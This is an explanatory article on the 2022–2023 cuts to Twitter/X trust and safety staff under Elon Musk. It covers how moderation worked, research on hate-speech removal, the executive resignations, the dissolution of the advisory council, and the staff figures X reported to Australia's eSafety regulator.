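# Cuts to Twitter and X Trust and Safety Staff under Elon Musk, 2022–2023

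## Twitter's trust and safety work before the takeover

Twitter was a social network where people posted short public messages. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought it for $44 billion on 27 October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. In his first year as owner, the company made deep cuts to trust and safety, the staff and systems that write a platform's content rules, detect violations and act on them. Two heads of the department left. The company also closed the Trust and Safety Council, a volunteer group of about 100 outside organisations that had advised it since 2016.

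Judging the effects of the cuts requires knowing what trust and safety staff did beforehand and how well it worked. Twitter (2023) told the French media regulator Arcom that in the first half of 2022 it made users delete 6,586,109 items that broke its rules and took action against 5,096,272 accounts.

### The path of a reported post

Posts could reach Twitter's safety staff when users reported them or software flagged them. Twitter described both routes in a report on January to June 2022 under Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which required large platforms to remove content illegal under the German criminal code.

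When someone in Germany reported a tweet as incitement to hatred, they selected the section of the German criminal code it seemed to break and stated whom it targeted. A content moderator first checked the tweet against the Twitter Rules, which applied worldwide. If it broke them, Twitter removed it everywhere. If not, the moderator checked it against German law and, if it was plainly illegal, hid it in Germany only. Doubtful cases went to a second or third reviewer, then to safety and legal specialists, and then to Twitter's own lawyers, who could consult an outside firm. They did so for seven of the 829,370 complaints received in those six months.

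Software found other posts before anyone complained. Twitter used keyword and text patterns to react quickly to new kinds of abuse, and machine-learning models trained on past violations to find familiar kinds. A person reviewed most of the flagged posts before the company acted. Platforms of this size collect far more suspect posts than people can read, so software scores each post and moderators work down from the highest score.

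The action Twitter could take depended on the rule. The hateful conduct policy, which barred attacks on people based on race, religion, sexual orientation, disability and similar traits, allowed Twitter to remove the tweet, suspend the account, or use visibility filtering, which means leaving a post online but showing it to fewer people. Twitter usually took no action on a complaint. It acted on 14.3% of the German complaints, with rates of 9.0% for those alleging incitement to hatred and 64% for those alleging child sexual abuse material. These rates are hard to read as a measure of moderation quality, because complainants chose the category themselves and some may have reported tweets they merely disliked.

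### Who did what

Several jobs lie along this path, and a headcount of "trust and safety staff" can include or leave out any of them.

Policy writers drafted the rules, decided how they applied to new cases and trained the moderators. Trust and safety engineers built and maintained the tools that detected, ranked and routed violations. According to Twitter's *TCO Regulation Report 2022*, a filing under the EU's regulation on terrorist content, reviewers went through a sample of each new automated check's hits one by one before it went live, and staff estimated how many actions it should normally produce. If the number later rose or fell sharply, engineers, data scientists and policy staff investigated. An automated check keeps running after the people who built it leave, but it still needs staff to notice when it goes wrong.

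Most moderators were not Twitter employees. The German team had more than 150 people, about 10% of them employed by Twitter and the rest by outsourcing firms. A company staffed this way can cut much of its reviewing capacity with little change in its number of employees, or cut many employees and keep most of its reviewing capacity.

Two other groups mostly worked outside the queue of reported posts. Investigators looked for coordinated campaigns, in which one operator, such as a government, ran a network of accounts posing as unconnected people. Each tweet in such a campaign may be harmless on its own, so a moderator who sees only that tweet will rightly leave it up. Public policy staff dealt with governments, regulators and outside groups. In Germany, those groups included three "trusted reporter" organisations that Twitter had authorised to flag content that might break European law.

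### How well it worked

The European Commission had for years tested how platforms handled hate speech under a voluntary code that Twitter joined in 2016. Organisations across the EU reported hate speech that they considered illegal and recorded how much of it the platforms removed. Twitter's removal rate rose from 35.9% in 2020 to 49.8% in 2021, when the average across platforms was 62.5%, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021). In 2022 Twitter's rate fell to 45.4%, according to PBS's *Twitter, other tech companies slip on removing hate speech, EU review says*. The average that year was 63.6%, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). The organisations did the 2022 test in the spring, before the sale, although the results came out in November.

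So Twitter was below average even on posts that somebody had reported to it. The best evidence on hate speech in general, reported or not, comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). The study drew 540,000 tweets from a dataset of all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour window dated 21 September 2022, five weeks before the sale. The sample had 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English dominated on Twitter (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three native speakers labelled every tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, and the lead author reviewed each tweet that any of them had marked as hateful. In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, the team checked which were still online.

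Hateful tweets were rare, at about 0.29% of tweets in the average language, but Twitter was so large that this meant roughly 225,000 a day across the eight languages. About 80% of the hateful tweets in the sample were still online five months later. The counts below come from the random samples in the eight languages.

| Content | Tweets in sample | Gone by February 2023 | Share gone |
|---|---|---|---|
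| Violent hate | 60 | 12 | 20.0% |
| Other hate | 646 | 132 | 20.4% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 635 | 50.0% |
| Scams | 147 | 83 | 56.5% |

Even the 20% figure overstates how much hate Twitter removed, because the researchers could not tell whether the company or the author had deleted an individual tweet. Only account suspensions were certainly Twitter's doing, and they explain the loss of 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted hate and 8.2% of those who had not. Hateful tweets were 0.2 percentage points more likely to be gone than ordinary tweets with similar features in the same language. The gap was 17 points for adult content and 29 points for scams.

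The sample had only 60 violent tweets, so the test could reliably detect a gap between violent and other hate only if it was about 15 points or more. Twitter may have given violent hate a modest priority that was too small to detect. The contrast between adult and hateful content comes largely from Turkish and Arabic, where Twitter suspended a great many accounts. In the other six languages together, 24% of adult tweets were no longer available, compared with 19% of hateful ones, and in the four country samples adult tweets were not measurably more likely to disappear than hateful ones. The scam result is more reliable because it holds in both sets of samples, although annotators often disagreed about what counted as a scam.

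The data were collected about ten minutes after posting, so they also omit anything Twitter blocked sooner. *HateDay* (2024), the paper that introduced the labelled dataset, acknowledges this gap. The researchers read only text, not images or video.

### Was it a shortage of people?

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated, for each language, how much hate the moderators could have stopped if they had worked efficiently.

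First, software scores every tweet for hatefulness. No classifier that they tried was accurate enough to remove posts by itself, and this included GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that they used without giving it examples or extra training. But the scoring models did rank well: half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Next, the simulation multiplies each score by the logarithm of one plus the likes, replies and shares that the tweet gathered in its first ten minutes, which moves hateful posts with an audience up the list. People then review from the top until their hours run out. The number of tweets they get through in a day is

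moderators × 100 tweets an hour × 8 hours ÷ 3 reviewers per tweet,

or about 267 tweets per moderator. Finally, the simulation assumes that every hateful tweet they reach comes down at once, and counts the share of all engagement with hate that this would have prevented. Engagement stands in for exposure, since the researchers had no view counts.

At Twitter's reported staffing levels, the figure averaged 24.5% across six languages. It was noticeably higher for English, French and German, and near zero for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter had reported no moderators for Indonesian or Turkish.

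The 24.5% is best read as a rough estimate of what the reduced workforce could have done with the traffic from before the sale, not as a description of Twitter in September 2022. The moderator counts come from a filing that X made in November 2023, after a year of cuts, because no earlier breakdown by language is public. The researchers assigned 31% of those moderators to hate speech, based on X's moderation decisions in 2024. They treat the result as a minimum for Twitter's staffing before the sale, which seems right. Assuming three reviewers per tweet is also cautious, since platforms normally use fewer, but assuming immediate and correct removal is optimistic.

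The simulation is more useful for estimating cost. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate would take about 21,700 moderators working on hate alone across the eight languages. This would cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Covering English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue. These numbers fall by two thirds if only one person reviews each tweet. The researchers conclude that hate stayed up because of how the company spent its money, not because removing it was technically impossible. Their case is good for English and German but weaker for Arabic and Turkish, where the software ranked hate poorly and moderation would therefore cost more.

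### Whose failure was it?

Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low removal rate mainly to the old team, although the February 2023 check came more than three months after Musk took over and the new management might be to blame for what was still online. They argue that the old team was in place for roughly the first month after the tweets appeared, when most enforcement probably happens, and that even blatant calls for violence were not removed promptly. They also found that accounts Musk's company later restored did not distort the result, since the data included only 69 tweets from 31 such accounts, and none were hateful.

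The evidence for the point about blatant violence is thin. It comes from a search of the whole day's tweets for nine phrases, such as direct calls to kill Jews or Muslims, which returned 90 matches, five of them genuine. Because the dataset captured tweets about ten minutes after posting, those five show that no filter caught them in that time, but they provide no evidence about the next five weeks.

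Twitter's German figures give the assumption about timing better support. Twitter acted on 118,938 complaints in early 2022. It dealt with 116,414 of them, or 98%, within 24 hours, and only one took longer than a week. This evidence is only suggestive, because the times are measured from the complaint rather than the tweet, and German law set deadlines that did not apply elsewhere.

Apart from tweets on the few restored accounts, the 20.4% gone by February includes everything the old team removed before the sale, along with anything the new staff removed or users deleted themselves. The old team's own share therefore cannot be larger than that. It probably would not have removed much more had it stayed, because it would have had to keep removing September's tweets in bulk through the winter, and nothing in the German timings suggests that it worked that way. Tonneau and colleagues also cite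 an earlier estimate that 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month.

### What Musk said he would change

Musk had often said that Twitter had become too restrictive, PBS reported. At the TED conference in April 2022, he argued that in doubtful cases a tweet should stay up. When Twitter announced the sale on 25 April, he called free speech "the bedrock of a functioning democracy", and the next day he said that by free speech he meant "that which matches the law". Most hate speech is legal in the United States, so this standard, taken literally, would have eliminated most of Twitter's hateful conduct policy there. In May he said that he would lift the permanent ban on Donald Trump.

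Musk's other theme was spam. The April announcement included a promise of "defeating the spam bots", automated accounts that push scams and advertising. In the 2026 audit, however, scams were the category that the old operation handled best. On 13 May he said the purchase was "temporarily on hold" while he looked into Twitter's estimate that fake and spam accounts made up less than 5% of its users. In July he tried to withdraw, accusing the company of understating the problem. Twitter sued to hold him to the contract, and in October he agreed to go ahead at the original price. On 27 October, the day the sale closed, he told advertisers in an open letter that Twitter could not become a "free-for-all hellscape".

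## October to December 2022: layoffs, Yoel Roth's resignation and the end of the advisory council

On his first day as owner, Musk fired chief executive Parag Agrawal and other senior executives and removed the board of directors. Yoel Roth, who ran trust and safety, expected to be fired next. He stayed for two weeks, publicly defending the company while arguing with Musk in private, and kept most of his department through the first layoffs.

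Roth had joined Twitter full time in 2015. He led the team that uncovered Russian accounts posing as Americans around the 2016 election. In May 2020 he put the first fact-checking label on a tweet by President Trump, as he recalled in an interview with Poynter (2023). Months before the sale closed, he wrote down a list of limits to avoid making emotional decisions afterwards, he said in KCBX's *The former Head of Trust and Safety at Twitter* (2022). The limits were that he would not break the law or lie publicly, and that he would stay only while the company made decisions under its own policies, according to WHYY's *Twitter’s former safety chief warns Musk is moving fast and ‘breaking things’*.

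### Roth and Musk in the first week

Roth first met Musk a few hours after Musk had fired Roth's boss. Roth said in Frontline's television documentary *Elon Musk's Twitter Takeover* (2023) that a member of Musk's team wanted to turn off all the content moderation tools. Roth replied that work against terrorism and child abuse could not stop, and Musk agreed. Musk also told Roth he did not want Twitter to cause violence in Brazil, which was in the middle of an election.

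Trolls then flooded the site with racist posts to test the new owner. Musk told Roth to remove all of them, including slurs aimed at nobody in particular, which went further than Twitter's rules. Roth thought Musk was worried about advertisers. Roth also persuaded Musk not to make a one-off exception for the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site that Twitter had suspended for misgendering a government official. Musk restored the account after Roth left.

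Most of this account comes from Roth, who had good reason to resent Musk by the time he gave the Frontline interview. This makes the parts favourable to Musk easier to believe.

### The layoffs of 4 November

On Thursday 3 November Twitter emailed its staff that they would learn the next day whether they still had jobs. Many found out when they could no longer log in. About half of the 7,500 employees lost their jobs, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* (2022). The Quint put the total at almost 3,700.

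Roth was the first person inside the company to confirm the scale of the layoffs, in a tweet, according to The Business Standard's *Twitter says 50% of staff laid off*. He wrote that the layoffs had affected about 15% of the trust and safety organisation, compared with about 50% of the company, and that front-line moderators were the least affected.

The number of jobs in the 15% cut depends on whom Roth was counting. He led an organisation of about 220 people, 15% of which would be 33 jobs. He later said that about 2,200 people worldwide had worked on content moderation, a count that probably includes many contractors. The 4 November layoffs fell on Twitter's own employees, so it is not surprising that moderators, most of whom worked for outside firms, were less affected. *Twitter’s pared-down staff struggles with misinformation*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, applied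 the 15% to front-line moderators alone, which is not what Roth had written.

The figure also says little about specialists elsewhere in the company whose work affected safety. Former employees reported that Twitter had eliminated several whole teams:

- The human rights team worked to protect people at risk in conflicts.
- The Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, tried to make Twitter's algorithms more transparent and fair, according to VentureBeat. It checked, among other things, whether the software that decided which tweets to amplify was biased. Chowdhury had also launched a public contest that rewarded people for finding such biases, as Gizmodo (2022) noted.
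- An engineering team made the site more accessible to people with disabilities.

The cuts also reached staff working on safety products, policy, research and curation, according to Popular Science's *Elon Musk is axing entire departments at Twitter*. None of them reviewed reported posts as their main job, so losing them would barely affect a count of moderators or how fast Twitter answered complaints in the following week.

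The layoffs came four days before the US midterm elections. An employee told the Associated Press that the cuts included people who led the civic integrity teams, which dealt with election misinformation. While preparing the layoffs, Twitter had also sharply reduced the number of employees who could look into an account's history, which it described as a precaution against "insider risk". Investigators need that access to tell whether someone is using an account maliciously.

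On the day of the layoffs, researchers reported three posts with debunked claims of election fraud to Twitter. The posts were still up the following Monday, and Twitter told Common Cause, a voting rights group, that they were "under review". Common Cause said it used to get decisions faster, sometimes within hours. Three posts are a small sample, but the group had dealt with Twitter regularly, and it also noticed that a generic email address had replaced its usual contacts.

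### Musk's reasons

Musk defended the layoffs by tweeting that there was "no choice when the company is losing over $4M/day", which would be about $1.5 billion a year. He gave no breakdown of the losses. He had taken on more than $12 billion in debt for the purchase. The following week, he wrote in an email to staff that Twitter might not survive the coming downturn without substantial subscription revenue.

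In a podcast interview that Frontline quoted, Musk later described how he had chosen which employees to keep. He wanted people who were exceptional at a critical job, had a good effect on others, put the company's interests before their own and were willing to work hard. He said that willingness to work hard had not been part of Twitter's culture.

On 4 November Musk blamed a "massive drop in revenue" on activist groups that had pressed advertisers to leave, and accused them of trying to "destroy free speech in America". He said that nothing about content moderation had changed, and he did not present the layoffs as a way to loosen the rules. Later that day he added that Twitter's commitment to moderation "remains absolutely unchanged".

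He later described looser rules, saying on the podcast that Twitter now made "more of an allowance for what some might call hate speech" but would not recommend it to users. Enforcing that policy would still require people and software to find the hate speech.

Cost-cutting explains the first round of layoffs fairly well, since an owner who mainly wanted less moderation would probably not have spared the moderation department. But Musk may have spared it for other reasons. Two employees who kept their jobs credited Roth with protecting his team by making it useful to Musk's plans. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who sat on the Trust and Safety Council, thought that Musk would have replaced the moderators with "yes" men if he could, but held back because doing so would make Twitter unworkable. Cost-cutting also does not explain why he eliminated the human rights and machine-learning ethics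 teams entirely but cut other teams only in part.

### Paid verification and the resignations of 10 November

During these two weeks Musk often pointed his followers to Roth's tweets as the most reliable account of how Twitter was enforcing its rules, and defended him when supporters demanded his dismissal over old comments they considered biased. Shacknews' *Twitter Head of Trust and Safety Yoel Roth quits the company* (2022) reports that on 9 November Musk shared a thread in which Roth said his team had curbed the surge in hate speech and reduced harmful content in search by about 95% from an earlier baseline. The same day Roth joined Musk on a public audio call to reassure advertisers.

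In private, Roth was spending more and more time on what he called impulsive and erratic questions and decisions. Musk asked his team to block posts supporting the advertising boycott. Roth and others refused because the posts were ordinary political speech. Roth also resisted requests to ban users who had broken no rule, and wondered how long Musk would keep listening.

Since 2009, a check mark had meant that Twitter had confirmed who ran an account. Musk badly wanted paid verification and decided to give the same mark to anyone who subscribed to Twitter Blue for about $8 a month, without checking their identity. Roth's team wrote a long document that predicted impersonation and proposed safeguards, but the company largely ignored it.

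Twitter launched the service on 9 November, and impersonators bought check marks at once. One posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free, while others posed as Nestlé and Lockheed Martin. Late that night Musk emailed staff that the "absolute top priority" was to find and suspend verified bots, trolls and spam. He had cut half the company the week before, which left far fewer people to do it. But the failure resulted from a product decision made against the advice of safety staff who were still there, and a fully staffed department would have faced just as many impersonators.

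Roth resigned the next day, 10 November. So did the heads of information security (Lea Kissner), privacy (Damien Kieran) and compliance (Marianne Fogarty). Unlike Roth, these three were responsible for keeping Twitter in line with a 2011 data security order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Twitter had broken the order by using data that people had given to secure their accounts to target advertising at them. In May 2022 it paid $150 million for this and accepted stricter terms. The three left one day before Twitter's next compliance report was due, according to The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022).

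A lawyer on the privacy team told colleagues that morning that the legal department planned to have engineers certify for themselves that new products complied with the order. The lawyer also recalled hearing Alex Spiro, then head of legal, say that Musk was "not afraid of the FTC", according to the message quoted in Platformer's *Inside the Twitter meltdown*. The agency responded publicly the same day, saying that it was following events "with deep concern" and that "no CEO or company is above the law". Musk assured staff that Twitter would obey the letter and spirit of the order, as O'Brien reported in *As Musk warns of Twitter’s potential collapse* (2022).

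The FTC's warning concerned privacy and security rather than content moderation, and the agency would not say whether it was investigating.

### The contractor cuts

Two days later, on Saturday 12 November, Twitter dismissed a large number of contractors without notice. Many found out when they lost access to the company's systems, and their managers found out when the contractors disappeared from those systems.

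Twitter is usually said to have cut about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors. The figure comes from a tweet by Casey Newton, the founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, who cited unnamed company sources. Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Fires Majority Of Twitter’s External Contractors* (2022) reproduced the tweet. Twitter gave no number. CNBC saw internal messages confirming that the cuts were large, but its report, carried by NECN, also credited Platformer for the 4,400 figure. Axios' *Elon Musk culls Twitter contractors after mass employee layoffs* (2022) cited sources who confirmed cuts in content moderation and other fields but gave no total. Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, tweeted an estimate of more than 3,000. Thousands of people almost certainly lost their jobs, but the 4,400 figure depends on Newton's sources alone.

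Not all of the 4,400 dismissed contractors were moderators. Newton listed real estate and marketing alongside content moderation among the areas affected, and later added the infrastructure that kept the site running. Roberts said in Ortutay and O'Brien's *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts* (2022) that almost all moderators were contractors, but many contractors did other jobs. Roth's figures suggest that about 2,200 people worked on content moderation before the sale. If so, at least half of the 4,400 did other work, even if every moderator was a contractor and was dismissed.

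Some contractors did skilled detection work. Melissa Ingle, a data scientist, wrote algorithms that looked for political misinformation in countries including the United States, Brazil and Japan. She lost access to her work email on the Saturday and heard from the contracting firm two hours later. Other contractors had been in limbo since 4 November, when Twitter laid off the employees who supervised them and signed their time cards.

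Musk then told the remaining employees to commit to an "extremely hardcore" Twitter or leave. Thousands resigned that week, according to Business Insider's *Apple, Google app review teams scrutinise Musk's Twitter*. Layoff counts exclude these resignations, so they understate how many staff the company lost.

### What Roth said after he left

Roth explained his resignation in a *New York Times* essay on 18 November. He wrote that a company that made policy by "unilateral edict" had little need for a trust and safety department to develop its rules from principles. He hoped that advertisers, regulators and especially the app stores run by Apple and Google would restrain Musk.

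Roth had called Twitter safer by some measures under Musk. When an interviewer at a Knight Foundation conference on 29 November asked whhe still thought so, he answered "No", according to Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022). He said that the company no longer had enough people for safety work. Both claims can be true, since a company can clear one wave of slurs from search results without having the staff to keep doing such work. Roth admitted, however, that he did not know how many people remained, because the company had turned off its staff directory. Twitter said in a blog post that week that the trust and safety team "remains strong and well-resourced".

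In December, Twitter users falsely accused Roth of condoning paedophilia, and Musk replied to one of the posts, "This explains a lot." Roth then received threats, and he told Frontline that after the *Daily Mail* published where he lived, he feared for his life.

Roth repeated this argument in testimony to Congress in February 2023, saying that nobody should make decisions about online speech behind closed doors or on "personal whims" (Roth, 2023, *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*). He also conceded errors from his time at Twitter, including the company's 2020 decision to block a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. He had recommended a milder step, but said that the case had no obvious right answer.

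By June 2023 Roth was calling Twitter's trust and safety programme "nonexistent". He told Poynter that only one person was left from his core team of policy staff and investigators. "Nonexistent" describes that team but exaggerates the cuts to the whole operation. X later reported that its global trust and safety staff had fallen by a third, according to *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, a release from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

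In a later *New York Times* essay, Roth argued that Trump's and Musk's attacks on him were part of a wider effort to coerce platforms. Reason's *A Former Twitter Executive's Highly Selective Concern About 'Coercive Influences'* replied that he saw coercion when Republicans criticised moderation decisions, but not when Democrats in power pressed platforms to suppress posts. This objection concerns Roth's politics more than his reasons for resigning, which were about how Musk made decisions.

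### The end of the Trust and Safety Council

Patricia Cartes, the Twitter employee who set up the Council, recruited experts from around the world who could warn Twitter how a new rule or product might affect people in their communities. Its members included civil rights and human rights organisations. One of its groups dealt with child exploitation and included the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The Council had no power to make decisions and did not review disputes over particular posts, according to O'Brien and Ortutay (2022) in *Musk’s Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council*.

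Shortly after the purchase, Musk promised a new "content moderation council" to help with major decisions, but he later dropped the idea. He sometimes polled his followers instead, and restored Trump's account after one poll in November. Eirliani Abdul Rahman, a member of the existing Council, told Fortune (2022) that Twitter stopped contacting the Council after the takeover and repeatedly rescheduled its meetings.

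Abdul Rahman, Anne Collier and Lesley Podesta resigned on 8 December. Their public letter said that research showed users' safety and wellbeing were declining, contrary to Musk's claims. They also feared a "two-tiered Twitter" that favoured people who could pay for verification (Silicon Republic, 2022). The same day, Twitter confirmed that the Council would meet the following Monday with staff including Ella Irwin, Roth's successor.

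Musk responded by amplifying criticism of the three former members and of Twitter's former leadership. He tweeted that it was "a crime that they refused to take action on child exploitation for years". Online attacks on the former members followed. On 12 December, some remaining Council members wrote to Twitter that such false accusations were endangering them, and demanded that the company stop misrepresenting their role.

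Twitter dissolved the Council by email that evening, less than an hour before the meeting. It wrote that it was reconsidering how to bring in "external insights" and that the Council was "not the best structure to do this". It promised to work "faster and more aggressively than ever before" on safety and to consult outside groups in "bilateral or small group meetings".

Sixteen former members answered Musk's accusation two days later in CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022). They wrote that they had never decided what happened to specific posts or accounts, and had no say in how Twitter handled illegal content such as child sexual abuse material or how much it invested in fighting it. They were plainly right about the Council's role, since members without authority over enforcement could not have refused to enforce anything.

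Musk's charge, as he worded it, is wrong even if it was aimed at the old management. Roth testified that Twitter removed nearly 600,000 accounts for child sexual exploitation in the second half of 2021. That figure does not show whether the company did enough, because it does not measure how much abuse Twitter missed.

The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a Council member, objected that the Council had helped platforms understand how to counter attacks on reporters. CPJ (2022) was especially worried because Musk's statements about journalists were becoming more hostile. Amnesty International USA's *Twitter’s Decision to Disband Safety Council Threatens Wellbeing of Users* (2022) predicted more abuse, particularly of women and marginalised groups, and noted that Musk had also fired the human rights team and restored banned accounts. Twitter could always ignore the Council's advice,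 so Cartes overstated the Council's power in saying that there were now "no more checks and balances". But the company did lose early warnings from outsiders, only weeks after it had laid off many of the employees who might have given the same warnings.

Twitter would also have needed staff to hold the smaller meetings it had promised, but by 22 December it had laid off half of its policy team, as Robison reported in *More Twitter workers were just laid off, including half the policy team* (2022). X later confirmed to eSafety that it had not replaced the Council with another advisory body on user safety, according to DT Next's *Australia slams Musk's X for massive cuts in trust, safety teams*.

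## 2023: further cuts, Ella Irwin's resignation and the first detailed staff figures

On 6 January 2023 Twitter laid off at least a dozen more trust and safety workers in Dublin and Singapore. They included Nur Azhar Bin Ayob, who led site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region, and Analuisa Dominguez, the senior director of revenue policy, as Wagner reported in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (2023). Wagner's sources said that Twitter had also cut workers from the teams for misinformation policy, global appeals and state media.

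Ella Irwin, who had joined Twitter in June 2022 and taken over from Roth after he resigned, confirmed the cuts but disputed some of the details. She told Reuters that Twitter had "thousands of people" moderating content and had "not made cuts to the teams that do that work daily", according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation* (2023). She said Twitter had cut some roles in areas with too little "volume" and others when it put two teams under one leader. She also said it had added staff to its appeals department.

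Wagner's sources and Irwin may both have been right, since a company can dismiss people who set appeals policy and hire more people to process appeals. But the number of cases an employee handles is a poor measure of how much a safety job matters. A specialist in state media handles few cases, and any one of them may involve a government campaign that reaches millions of people.

### Irwin's approach

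According to current and former employees cited in *Elon Musk loses two Twitter safety executives in one week* (Counts and Alba, 2023), Musk trusted Irwin more than most of his executives, and she would both enforce his content decisions and argue for them. She was heavily involved in account suspensions and often replied to users whose accounts Twitter had blocked.

Irwin moved Twitter towards more automated moderation and towards limiting the reach of hateful posts instead of removing them. In December 2022 she told Fortune that hate speech was down significantly, measured by how many times users saw hateful tweets. By that measure, hiding a tweet from most users works nearly as well as deleting it.

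Twitter set out this policy in April 2023 in *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*. It described visibility filtering as an existing tool and admitted that it had not been open about using it. Under the policy, a tweet with limited reach would carry a public label naming the rule it might have broken, and Twitter would not place advertisements next to it. Users could object to a label on their tweet, but Twitter did not promise to answer them and was still working on a way to appeal. The labels went live on 24 April, at first only for hateful conduct, as Engadget reported in *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach* (2023).

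Outsiders could now see which tweets Twitter had restricted and why. This made the company more open, but it also let any author with a large following turn a label into a public dispute.

### The documentary and Irwin's resignation

Such a dispute came within six weeks, after the Daily Wire, a conservative media company, made its documentary *What Is a Woman?* free to watch on Twitter on 1 June. The film, by the commentator Matt Walsh, attacks transgender medical care for children and teenagers. Twitter had earlier cancelled a deal over the film, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald article *Twitter executive responsible for content safety resigns after Elon Musk criticism*.

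Twitter's moderation staff labelled the film as hateful and limited its reach, citing two instances of misgendering (referring to a transgender person by a gender other than their own). By then Twitter had dropped its explicit ban on misgendering, but its staff still treated some cases as harassment. Jeremy Boreing, the Daily Wire's co-founder, complained about the restriction in 16 tweets. Musk replied that it was "a mistake by many people at Twitter" and that misgendering was "definitely allowed", as The Spokesman-Review reported in *Twitter's head of trust and safety resigns* (2023).

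Irwin resigned the same day. That Friday, Musk shared the film and wrote that every parent should watch it. Three weeks later it had more than 185 million views, according to Fortune (2023).

The staff had used the tool that Twitter had promoted in April as a middle way between leaving posts up and taking them down. It did not help, because Musk disagreed with the staff about whether the film broke a rule.

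A.J. Brown, the head of brand safety, resigned that week too. Brown's job was to keep advertisements away from content advertisers might object to. Musk had said in March that advertising revenue had fallen 50% since October. He had just hired Linda Yaccarino, an advertising executive from NBCUniversal, as chief executive to improve relations with advertisers. Brown did not comment on the resignation.

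Irwin gave no reason at the time. In October 2023 she told NBC News that there was "no longer alignment" between the company and her "nonnegotiable principles", according to The Hill's *Former Twitter employee on working for Musk*. One of those principles was that the company should not promote, advertise or amplify hate speech or graphic violence. Her explanation fits the dispute over the film, which was about limiting its reach, not removing it. But she gave it four months later, while still under a nondisclosure agreement.

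Irwin also said that emotion influenced Musk's decisions more than she had expected and made some of them impulsive. Roth had said much the same, but the criticism carries more weight from Irwin because she had spent months defending Musk's policies. She praised his habit of "questioning everything" and said she would consider returning if a lot changed.

### The election integrity team

In August 2023 the company, by then called X, announced that it was expanding its safety and elections team to combat manipulation and find fake accounts. In late September, days after Yaccarino had repeated that the team would grow, X cut its existing election integrity team. Musk confirmed the cut on 27 September, writing that the team had been "undermining election integrity" and was "gone" (The Hill, *Elon Musk makes cuts to X's election integrity team*, 2023). Duffy (2023) noted that it was unclear whether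 he had evidence for the accusation.

The numbers come from the technology news site The Information, which cited an unnamed source. It reported that X had dismissed four people in Dublin, including Aaron Rodericks, the leader of the election integrity team. X executives had told the Dublin staff that the company did not need election integrity employees in Europe, according to TheWrap. The team had about two dozen members before the takeover. No more than six people still worked on disrupting threats, most of them in North America, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Axes Half of X's Election Integrity Team*.

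If so, Musk exaggerated when he said the team was gone, but it had lost about three quarters of its people in a year. Losing four jobs would barely change the headcount of a department of nearly 3,000.

### The figures X gave to eSafety

The first detailed staff figures became public because of an Australian law. On 21 June 2023 the regulator eSafety ordered X to explain how it had dealt with online hate between 24 January 2022 and 31 May 2023. X's answers included staff numbers for the day of the sale and for 31 May, the day before Irwin resigned. The table below shows the worldwide figures from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

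| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Posts lost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety | 4,062 | 2,849 | 1,213 | -30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | 224 | -80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | 56 | -52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | 308 | -12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | 53 | -78% |

X kept most of its moderators but lost most of its trust and safety engineers. Seven months after the sale, it had about 43 moderators for each engineer, up from about 10. The loss of engineers fits badly with Irwin's move towards automation, since automated checks need engineers to maintain them. With 55 engineers worldwide, X could do much less of this maintenance, unless it had simplified its systems or engineers elsewhere in the company had taken over some of the work.

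The table also doesn't show what many of the lost jobs were. If no one appears in two categories, engineers and moderators account for 588 of the 1,213 jobs lost. The other 625 were held by people who were neither, a group that shrank by 59%, from 1,063 in October 2022 to 438 in May 2023. Even if the total includes public policy staff, they account for only 53 of those 625 losses.

X did not break this group down. It may have included policy writers and investigators, as well as the team leads, quality auditors and trainers whom X lists as supporting its moderators in its *DSA Transparency Report*, a filing under the EU's Digital Services Act. Moderators rose from 67% to 83% of trust and safety staff. Most of the cuts fell on other staff, so Irwin's claim in January that Twitter had spared its daily moderation teams is roughly consistent with X's figures.

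Based on X's figures, the eSafety Commissioner also reported that trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region fell by 45% and that X lost all of its public policy staff in Australia. After its Australian policy and safety staff had gone, X had no formal contact with First Nations organisations up to the end of May 2023, although it had worked with many of them before. X also said it had not had a team, or any full-time staff, dedicated only to hateful conduct at any time since January 2022. Broader teams handled the subject, which may explain why Wagner's sources described cuts to a unit for hate speech and harassment.

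### Choosing the starting date

X also reported that it had 3,317 trust and safety staff in January 2022. That number grew by 745, or 22%, in the nine months before Musk arrived, so the fall from January 2022 to May 2023 is only 14%, less than half the usually cited figure.

The October figure is the right baseline for counting the jobs lost under Musk. The overall cut was modest compared with the January figure, which is more useful for judging whether X had unusually few staff by Twitter's own recent standards. Twitter may have hired temporary staff for the Brazilian and US elections in autumn 2022, in which case some of the jobs would have ended anyway. But temporary hiring of reviewers would not explain the loss of four in five engineers.

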